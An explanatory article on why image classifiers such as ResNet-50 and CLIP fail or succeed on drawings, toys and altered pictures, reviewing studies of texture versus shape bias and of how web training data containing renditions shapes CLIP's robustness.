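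Adding photographs to the training set did improve accuracy on difficult photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that Hendrycks and several others had selected in 2019 because they were hard for ResNet-50 to classify. The additional training photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment with AugMix raised it only to 3.9%. On renditions, DeepAugment with AugMix helped more than the additional photographs, so what to add to the training set depends on which kind of unfamiliar pictures the classifier will be used on.

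Hendrycks and colleagues took the success of augmentation as evidence that the networks relied heavily on texture, since drawings and toys keep an object's shape but change its surface. The evidence is indirect, because the distortions also change colours and some shapes. Augmentation did little in another of their tests, where the training and test photographs differed by country. A ResNet-50 learned to identify types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from street photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. It misclassified 27.2% of new photographs from those countries and 56.7% of photographs from France. The error rate on the French photographs was 59.1% with DeepAugment and 55.4% with AugMix.

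The size of the drop is a poor measure by itself. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network, narrowed the gap in error rates between photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 percentage points. The gap narrowed because the network became much worse on photographs, where errors rose to 25.1%. Errors on renditions also rose, to 68.6%.

The 2020 error rates describe networks trained almost entirely on photographs. Later models trained on huge collections of web pictures do much better on the same test, but researchers still use ImageNet-R to study why the older networks fail. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) looked at which connections inside a network carry an unusually large part of the signal for each category. They then calculated how much these patterns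 of connections differ between categories, with 0 meaning no difference. For ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 for photographs and 0.078 for renditions. The difference was also smaller for renditions in two other networks.

This fits the high error rates, since a network has more trouble telling a drawn penguin from a drawn cheeseburger when the two produce similar patterns inside it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the figure for photographs covers 1,000 categories and the figure for renditions covers only 200. Khaitan and Banerjee also report that patterns vary more within a category for renditions, but in their numbers this is true for only two of the three networks.

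### A smaller drop on new photographs

Networks normally lose some accuracy on a new test set, even one that contains only photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured this loss by repeating ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. They took new pictures from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the old ones, and gave Mechanical Turk workers similar instructions, including the one to avoid drawings and paintings. They called the resulting set of 10,000 photographs ImageNetV2.

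All the networks that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of ResNet-152, for instance, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The newest networks lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of choosing whichever network did best on the old test pictures had inflated the scores, the newest networks should have lost the most. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder.

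They supported this with two easier versions of the new set. For each picture, they had recorded the share of workers who accepted it as an example of its category. They tried to match the shares for the original test pictures in the main version, and favoured pictures that more workers had accepted in the easier versions.

| Version of the new test set | Average share of workers accepting a picture | Average change in accuracy |
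|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures accepted by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Pictures with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points across them, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks of the preceding few years.

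Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that even the matched version was harder than Recht's group had intended. Each picture got about ten votes, so the recorded share of workers who accepted it is a rough estimate. A picture that 60% of all workers would accept has about a one in six chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. Flickr searches return many doubtful pictures, so some would have got into the new set by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Engstrom's group put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for this.

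The dispute affects how far to trust a published ImageNet score, but it makes little difference to the result for renditions. ResNet-50 lost 56 points when the pictures changed from photographs to renditions, far more than the 12 or 4 points estimated for new photographs.

### Egyptian cats

Researchers assembled both ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 for a purpose. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) tried to find out what ImageNet would have looked like if nobody had inspected the pictures. They started with LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pictures from web pages with their accompanying text. For each ImageNet category, they selected pictures whose text contained the category's name and was close in meaning to its definition. The resulting collection, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 categories.

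Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet. Its pictures also varied more within most categories, and the networks did worst where the variety was greatest. Shirali and Hardt trace this to ImageNet's annotators, who looked at each picture before accepting it and so tended to choose typical examples. LAIONet's pictures were selected by their text, which lets in whatever people put on the web under a category's name. The version of ImageNetV2 with the least agreement among workers was the most like LAIONet, which supports their explanation.

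For a few categories in which the networks' results differed between the two collections, the researchers printed random samples and suggested reasons. They wrote that, among Egyptian cats, the networks struggled mainly with statues and painted graphics, which are rare in ImageNet. They gave similar explanations for graphical hens and torches. They judged this from about ten pictures per category in each collection and did not count how many errors involved renditions. The samples do show that renditions turn up under an ordinary animal's name even when nobody searches for them specifically.

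*Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild* (2023) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers downloaded about 50 pictures from Google for each of several cat categories and gave them to existing networks without checking them first. ResNet-50 was right on 90% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the Persians, but only 24% of the Egyptian cats. The researchers then found that some of the Egyptian cat pictures were drawings or photographs of cat souvenirs.

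Some of the wrong answers were not animals. Of ResNet-50's 38 errors on Egyptian cats, four were "Mexican hairless" (a dog with large ears and almost no fur), two were "mask" and two were "comic book". The Vision Transformer, a newer type of network, produced the label "pedestal" four times and "vase" twice, which would make sense if the photographs showed statuettes.

The 24% comes from only 50 pictures, so it could easily be off by 12 points either way, and a few of the search results may not have shown a cat of any kind. Several other well-known networks scored zero on every cat category in this experiment, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran them. ResNet-50 was probably run correctly, since it did well on Siamese and Persian cats.

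## An image of a cat with elephant skin

The errors on drawings and toys suggested that networks have a texture bias, meaning they classify by surface pattern where a person would use shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had already tested this directly on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), using pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories. The best-known picture shows a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, the network that later misclassified nearly two in three renditions, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the altered picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

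A close-up of elephant skin, with no animal outline, got almost the same response as the altered cat. The top three labels for the skin were Indian elephant (81.4%), indri, a kind of lemur (10.3%), and black swan (8.2%). The elephant-skinned cat got the same three labels in the same order. These labels left about 0.1% for ImageNet's other 997 categories, including all five kinds of domestic cat. The finding became one of the most influential claims about image classifiers, and researchers still dispute what the experiment measured.

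### Making the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also turned photographs of objects into black silhouettes and into line drawings made with Canny's edge detector. Networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider on the line drawings. The networks might have needed texture, or they might have failed because the pictures looked nothing like the photographs in their training set. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed pictures with the rich surfaces of photographs, but with the shape of one object and the texture of another.

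Images like the cat with elephant skin were made with style transfer, which combines the layout of one picture with the surface of another. A trained network first processes both pictures. For the cat, the program records each filter's output at each position, which preserves where the edges are. For the elephant skin, it takes each pair of filters, multiplies their outputs at every position and adds up the products. If one filter gives 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another gives 3, 0 and 1, the total is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. Rearranging the positions doesn't change the total, so these sums describe the pattern of wrinkles without recording where each wrinkle was. The program then uses gradient descent to change the pixels of a new picture, instead of the network's weights, until its edges resemble the cat's and its sums resemble the skin's.

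The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal pictures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and the pictures of manufactured objects showed many copies together, such as many bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks in their main test classified correctly, so failure to recognise the original pictures could not explain a network's answer to a mixture. They made 1,280 mixtures and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

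### People and networks on the same pictures

Ten people viewed the mixtures in a dark room. Each picture appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by a patch of visual noise meant to limit further processing in the brain, since the networks process a picture in a single pass. People then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them to choose the object they saw and told them there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories to the same 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

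Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet (the Toronto network of 2012) | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Another ten people had instructions to ignore the shapes and click on the textures. They still showed a substantial shape bias.

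The human figure may be too high, however. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the icons were silhouettes, which could have steered people towards shape when they were unsure. Many of the textures are also hard to name, and someone who can't tell that a pattern comes from a clock mostly has to go by the outline. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify either the shapes or the textures in such mixtures. Agreement between their answers was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

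The networks' scores may be too low for a different reason. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, argued that the pictures contain much more texture than shape, because style transfer covers the entire picture, including the background, with elephant skin. They took an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed only the test pictures:

| Test pictures | Shape bias of the same ResNet-50 |
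|---|---|
| Original mixtures | 21.4% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% |
| White background | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% |

Shrinking the object helps because halving a cat's width and height leaves a quarter of the skin area but half the length of the outline. Wolff and Wolff also trained a smaller network on artificial pictures of plain shapes, colours and patterns. The network relied more on the features that covered more pixels, whatever their type, and this reversed when the researchers swapped which features were large and which were small. The two-feature cat classifier had a similar weakness, because recording fur on a larger numerical scale gave fur more influence.

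ResNet-50's 22% therefore depends partly on the pictures used. But the 66% isn't neutral either, because a white background makes the outline stand out, and there is no obvious way to decide how much elephant skin is equivalent to one cat outline. Wolff and Wolff did not test people on their altered pictures. On the original pictures, people saw the same excess of texture as the networks and still went by shape, so the objection explains the size of the networks' texture bias better than it explains the gap between networks and people.

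### Glass otters and scrambled camels

Unlike cats with elephant skin, glass animals are ordinary ornaments. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues gave AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, photographs of 20 glass figurines, ten of animals and ten of manufactured objects. Neither network's first answer was right for any of them. The wrong answers included "oxygen mask" for an otter, "can opener" for a polar bear, "web site" for a goose and "chain" for a fox.

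VGG-19 had the right answer among its five best guesses for only two figurines, a great white shark and a grand piano. Its first guess for the piano was "radio telescope". The researchers tried five more glass pianos, and the network missed all of them. For 15 of the 20 figurines, it gave the correct category a confidence below 0.1%, the level each category would get if the network spread its confidence evenly over all 1,000. Many of the wrong answers were glass or metal kitchenware, which suggests that the surface strongly influenced the network's guesses.

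Texture doesn't explain all the errors in the study, though. Baker and colleagues also filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, for example covering a teapot in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape five times, the texture four times and neither 31 times. It labelled an aeroplane with otter fur a "hatchet". The network gave the shape's category more confidence than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only three of the 20 animals.

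The researchers suspected that the networks used short stretches of outline and ignored how they fitted together. To test this, they cut up six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and rearranged the parts while keeping most of the local curves. The right category stayed among the network's five best guesses for five of the six. People who had one second to look identified the scrambled objects 23% of the time. The researchers then gave the intact silhouettes saw-toothed edges. People had no trouble recognising these, but the network could no longer classify them accurately.

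Six silhouettes are a small sample, but the result suggests that networks use something between texture and shape as most people understand them. A network can respond to the curve of a camel's hump regardless of where the hump is.

### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn to use texture because it is enough to do well on ImageNet. They supported this with BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of a picture and ignores how they are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its five guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. If so, texture is a shortcut that works as long as every cat in the pictures has fur.

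To remove the shortcut, the researchers built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One tabby might have the brushwork of a seascape and the next the flat colours of a poster. The surface therefore no longer predicts the label, but the outline mostly survives. The researchers used a different, faster style-transfer method from the one used for the test mixtures, so that a network could not do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

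On the repainted pictures, the 9-pixel BagNet's score fell to 10.0%, even after it had trained on them. ResNet-50 scored 16.4% if it had trained only on photographs and 79.0% if it had also trained on repainted ones. The retrained network scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, partly because its training started from weights already fitted to photographs. Its shape bias on the mixtures rose from 22% to 81%. The network's design was the same, so the original texture bias must have come largely from the training pictures.

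Training on repainted pictures alone lowered accuracy on photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%, with one guess allowed per photograph. Training on both photographs and repainted pictures, and then again on photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%. That version was also better at locating objects in photographs, scoring 75.1 on a standard test compared with 70.7 for the original.

Geirhos and colleagues also argue that relying on shape makes networks more robust to damaged pictures, but their results are mixed. On a test with 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and snow, the ordinary network had an error score of 76.7, where lower is better. The network with a shape bias of 81% scored 77.3, because it did better on noise but much worse on some kinds of blur. Training on both photographs and repainted pictures lowered the score to 69.3, but the greater variety of training pictures may explain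 that improvement just as well as shape does. In later tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, style transfer helped only modestly on renditions.

The rise in shape bias is also hard to interpret. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that training on stylized pictures raised networks' scores about as much as removing the background texture from the test pictures raised the scores of ordinary networks.

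### Cropping, colour and blur

Classifiers can be made to rely more on shape without repainting a million photographs. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of the texture bias to the random cropping of training photographs. Each crop usually covers between 8% and 100% of a photograph. A small crop of a cat may show only its flank but is still labelled "cat", so fur is a more reliable guide than the outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped only from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

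They then returned to random crops and added simple changes to the training pictures one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
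| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, which also supplied line drawings for ImageNet-R. Colour distortion produced most of the improvement on them but raised shape bias by only six points. The later steps raised shape bias by another 36 points and accuracy on sketches by about two points. A higher shape bias is therefore a poor predictor of how much a network will improve at recognising drawings.

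Hermann and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks have a built-in difficulty with shape. They trained networks to name either the large letter or the small ones in pictures such as a big H made of little S's. The networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. This agrees with the Stylized-ImageNet result that the same design can learn to classify images by shape. The two groups differ mainly on which part of training matters, since Hermann's group changed how the program presents the photographs and Geirhos's group replaced them.

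### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues reject the conclusion that these networks are inherently biased towards texture. They argue that testing networks on images with conflicting shape and texture shows which feature determines the answer in those images, but not which one the networks depend on to classify ordinary pictures. So they weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories and measured how much accuracy remained.

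They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid leaves large parts such as a head intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up most parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

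| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but lost nearly three quarters of it when the images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. If it relied on fur alone, shuffling should have reduced its accuracy only slightly, because every piece of the cat still has fur on it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning parts and short contours. This fits the result with the saw-toothed silhouettes.

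However, the two treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network in other ways. Smoothing lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth but people's by only 2%, so the network still depended on texture more than people did.

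The results of the conflict test and the suppression test can both be right. The two-feature cat classifier, with weights of 1 for shape and 2 for texture, follows texture whenever the two conflict. With its texture input set to 0, it still classifies every cat and cup correctly, because shape is enough when no texture signal conflicts with it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a large move towards shape in its own networks on the conflict test, but it accepts this distinction and claims only a change in preference.

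Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture and what counts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local textures with an object's global shape, and they count a crowd of bottles as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count small contours and parts as shape. A network that responds to the curve of an ear wherever it appears could therefore be described as using either texture or shape. The papers do contradict each other on a narrower point, which is whether a network learns little besides texture when texture is sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that it might, but the shuffled photographs are evidence that ResNet-50 learned more than that.

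Kim and colleagues object that the shape bias score ignores how often a network matches either the shape or the texture. A network that matches the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. They also criticise the short list of 16 categories, because the category a network ranks highest may not be on it. Across a range of convolutional networks, the top-ranked of all 1,000 categories matched the shape of a mixture in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. On these averages, the short list distorts the result by making the networks look less biased towards texture, since shape's share of the matches rises from 16% to 40%.

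Their replacement test presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten categories that are easiest to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that are easiest to recognise by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A network scores 1 point if it ranks the right category first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. ResNet-50 got 49% of its combined score from the texture categories, compared with a texture preference of 77% on the old test. The new test measures how well a network can use each feature on its own, so it doesn't show whether the network would classify an elephant-skinned cat by shape or by texture. The 49% also depends on how difficult the chosen pictures are to recognise.

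### Vision transformers and models that use language

Newer networks rely on shape more often. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and calculates how each patch relates to all the others, so it can combine distant parts of an outline in its early layers. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their network, ViT-22B, came closer to people's balance of shape and texture than any earlier network.

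Training with language also seems to help. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report a shape bias of about 60% for a large CLIP vision transformer on the original mixtures, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture to shape in networks trained with help from language, measured on its own conflict pictures, which are based on a small version of ImageNet.

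Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model so that users can ask about pictures in words. They showed each model the mixtures with a list of the 16 categories and asked which one best described the image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they asked for a short description instead, most models scored between 54.1% and 73.2%, with outliers as low as 38.2%. They knew of only one kind of model that matched people's shape bias, image generators adapted to work as classifiers.

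These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, so the figures are for systems several generations old. Some more recent scores are not directly comparable. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the category scores instead of a single share for all the pictures.

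These models' results also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for shape in only one of three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, when they used the original mixtures, but in all three when they used their own pictures. In the suppression test, CLIP's results were close to people's.

The wording of the question also affects a vision-language model's score. Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% by asking for texture or shape, without changing any weights and with little effect on accuracy.

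## Recognition of drawings and toys after training on web images

CLIP was the network that came closest to people when researchers weakened one cue at a time in photographs, and it also recognises drawings and toys far better than ResNet-50. Its largest version correctly names 88.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R, although it never trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP may have learned a more general idea of what a cat looks like than earlier networks did, or it may do well because the web pictures it trained on included plenty of drawings and toys. When researchers later trained CLIP again on natural images alone, its accuracy on renditions was less than half that of a network trained on an ordinary sample of web pictures.

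### Matching pictures with captions

ImageNet's builders paid people to check every picture against a fixed list of categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead collected 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with text that people had already put next to it.

CLIP consists of two networks trained together. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. To compare a picture with a text, the program scales both lists to the same overall size, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products to get a similarity between −1 and 1. During training, the program takes a large batch of picture-text pairs and predicts which text belongs to each picture. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a post introducing the network, reports 32,768 candidate texts for each picture.

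Suppose that, in a batch of three image-caption pairs, a photograph of a knitted toy has a similarity of 0.28 with its own caption, "knitted cat for sale", 0.26 with "our tabby asleep on the sofa" and 0.10 with "red truck for hire". The program multiplies these by a scale factor, say 100, raises e to the power of each result and divides each by their total. This gives the knitted cat's caption a confidence of 0.88, the tabby's 0.12 and the truck's almost zero. The logarithmic loss is 0.13. Gradient descent then adjusts both networks so that the photograph moves closer to its own caption and further from the other two.

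In this example, mistaking the toy for the live tabby increases the loss. Captions often mention that something is a drawing, a toy or a statue, so CLIP can lower its loss by recognizing the medium as well as the subject. With an ImageNet label such as "tabby", recognizing the medium does not lower the loss.

To classify pictures with CLIP, a user only has to write down the categories. For cats and dogs, the program compares each picture with "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the more similar text. The text network turns each phrase into a list of numbers that serve as the weights in the simple weighted-sum model, so the user doesn't have to supply labelled pictures. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

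CLIP's answer depends heavily on which categories the user lists. OpenAI tested it on pictures of faces, with a list that included race labels and terms such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the people aged 20 or under into one of the offensive categories. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, the figure fell to about 8.7%, with no change to the network's weights. CLIP can likewise label a picture "toy cat" only if that category is on the list.

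### From 37.7% to 88.9%

OpenAI compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's own test photographs, but on the renditions in ImageNet-R, ResNet-101 scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%. Two of the best earlier models came much closer to CLIP, scoring 74.7% and 80.0% on ImageNet-R in the comparison by Radford and colleagues.

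The researchers also fitted a final layer to ImageNet's labelled photographs, using the features CLIP had already learned. This raised accuracy on ImageNet's test set by almost ten points but did not improve average accuracy on seven other test sets designed to measure robustness. Much of the gain was therefore specific to ImageNet's photographs.

Radford and colleagues attributed CLIP's success on renditions partly to the creative content in its training data. Its results on handwritten digits also suggest that the training pictures mattered. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people, and OpenAI cites this as an example of poor performance on images that the training data didn't cover. A handwritten 7 is a much simpler shape than a drawn cat, so a network that could recognize shapes in general should have classified the digits accurately.

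CLIP differed from earlier networks in its training pictures, its use of captions and its loss function, and researchers disagreed about which of these made it robust. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) attributed its robustness to the variety of the pictures and found that the captions contributed little. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde tested this in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (2022) by training ordinary classifiers on web pictures. Their program labelled each picture with a category name found in its caption, such as "elephant", and dropped pictures whose captions matched no category.

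On two web collections, some of these ordinary classifiers were more robust than CLIP-style networks trained on the same data, so CLIP's method of matching pictures to captions is not essential for robustness. On a third collection, from Flickr, the ordinary classifiers were always less robust. The choice of captions also mattered. In one comparison with just over two million Flickr pictures, a better list of search terms raised a CLIP-style network's average accuracy on four difficult test sets, including ImageNet-R, from 8.7% to 10.8%.

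### Removing the closest matches

A large web collection may contain the test pictures themselves, or near copies of them. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) checked whether this explained CLIP's scores. They used LAION-400M, the open web collection in which other researchers later found the Egyptian cat statues. Removing repeated pictures left about 200 million, which they call LAION-200M. A small CLIP network trained on this smaller set scored 72.6% on ImageNet-R, nearly the same as one trained on the full collection.

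The similarity of two pictures was measured by comparing the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP network produced for them. About 3.1% of the line drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A network trained on LAION also did better on sketches with closer matches. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose nearest match had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

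A typical drawing of a cat is both easier to recognise and more likely to have a close match on the web, so this correlation doesn't prove that the matches caused the high scores. To test this, the researchers removed the matches and trained new networks. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. For example, if the nearest ImageNet picture to a drawn cat had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted any LAION picture whose similarity to the drawing was above 0.6. They also added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION, so that each test picture's closest match was equally similar in both collections.

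| Pictures removed from training | Number | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Closest matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Closest matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Closest matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 67.9% | 44.1% |

Accuracy fell by only a few points. The network in the third row scored 44.8% on the sketches, whereas an ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage and suggested that the scale and variety of its training data helped it learn more general features.

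They also pointed out that deleting the training pictures most similar to a test sketch of a dog removes other sketched dogs but leaves sketches of other animals and objects. A network might still learn from these how drawings represent things.

### Training without drawings

A year later, many of the same researchers distinguished near-duplicates from what they call domain contamination (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). In domain contamination, the training data contains the same kind of picture as the test, such as drawings, even if no single picture matches. To measure its effect, the researchers had to find and remove the drawings among 200 million pictures.

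The researchers began by hand-labelling 19,000 random pictures from LAION-200M and 12,000 from existing test sets. One of them sorted the LAION pictures into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

The researchers then used 13,000 of the labelled pictures to train several classifiers, all built on an existing CLIP network, and kept the rest for validation and testing. They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and made both strict enough that 98% of the validation pictures each accepted were of the right kind. As a result, the first classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and the second only 35% of the renditions, but LAION-200M was large enough for this not to matter. The first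 classifier selected about 57 million pictures, which became LAION-Natural, and the second selected about 16 million, which became LAION-Rendition.

With less strict settings, the same two classifiers gave a more balanced estimate of what each collection contained:

| Collection | Natural | Ambiguous | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet training set | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
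| LAION-200M after the 2023 removals | 63.0% | 25.2% | 11.8% |

LAION-200M has about 28 million renditions and ImageNet's training set has about 15,000. The last row shows that removing the closest matches to all six test sets left most of the drawings in place, which is why the 2023 experiment found such a small effect.

For the main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained small CLIP networks from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. They tested the networks on five collections of photographs and seven of renditions, after using the strict classifiers to remove pictures of the wrong kind from each collection. The table shows average accuracy.

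| Training set of 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The network trained only on natural images was slightly more accurate on photographs than the one trained on a random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions. All these figures are far below 88.9% because the networks were smaller, were trained on a seventh as many pictures as OpenAI's, and were tested on harder sets, some of which included quick doodles and infographics.

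The gap remained when the researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. At every size, the network trained on natural images had only around 40% of the other network's accuracy on most of the rendition tests. This agrees with the earlier ResNet-50 result, in which training on ten times as many labelled photographs barely reduced errors on ImageNet-R.

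### Partly coverage, partly generalisation

The experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues is good evidence that CLIP needed renditions in its training data to do so well, but their conclusion that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of generalisation is too strong. The rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The network trained on natural images scored 17.8%, which means a good deal of what it learned from them carried over to drawings.

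In another experiment, the researchers started with natural-image sets of different sizes and gradually added renditions. Networks that had more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Apparently, the networks learned useful features from the natural images and then learned to use them on simpler pictures from a small number of drawings. Texture-free copies of the training pictures had a similar effect in the two-feature cat classifier.

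When the researchers varied the mixture of renditions and natural images but kept the total fixed, the best overall results came from one rendition for every one to three natural images, according to the paper's main text. A caption gives the reverse ratio, one to three renditions for every natural image. The main text's version is more plausible because the set with 16 million renditions, which did well on both kinds of test, had about 2.6 natural images for each rendition.

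The comparison didn't control which subjects appeared in each set, so a network trained on natural images may have failed to recognize some things because it was trained on fewer pictures of them. But its good results on photographs make this unlikely to explain most of the drop. The random sample also contained many ambiguous pictures, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements, and these may have helped the network trained on it more than the share of clear renditions suggests.

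The result also applies more to drawings than to toys. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted pictures mainly by texture, usually counting those with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. A sharp photograph of a plush cat has fine texture, so LAION-Natural could contain many plush cats. The researchers even labelled 22 of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R as natural and another 119 as ambiguous. To measure how much CLIP's recognition of toys depends on seeing toys in training, researchers would need a filter that removes toys and statues however realistic their surfaces are.

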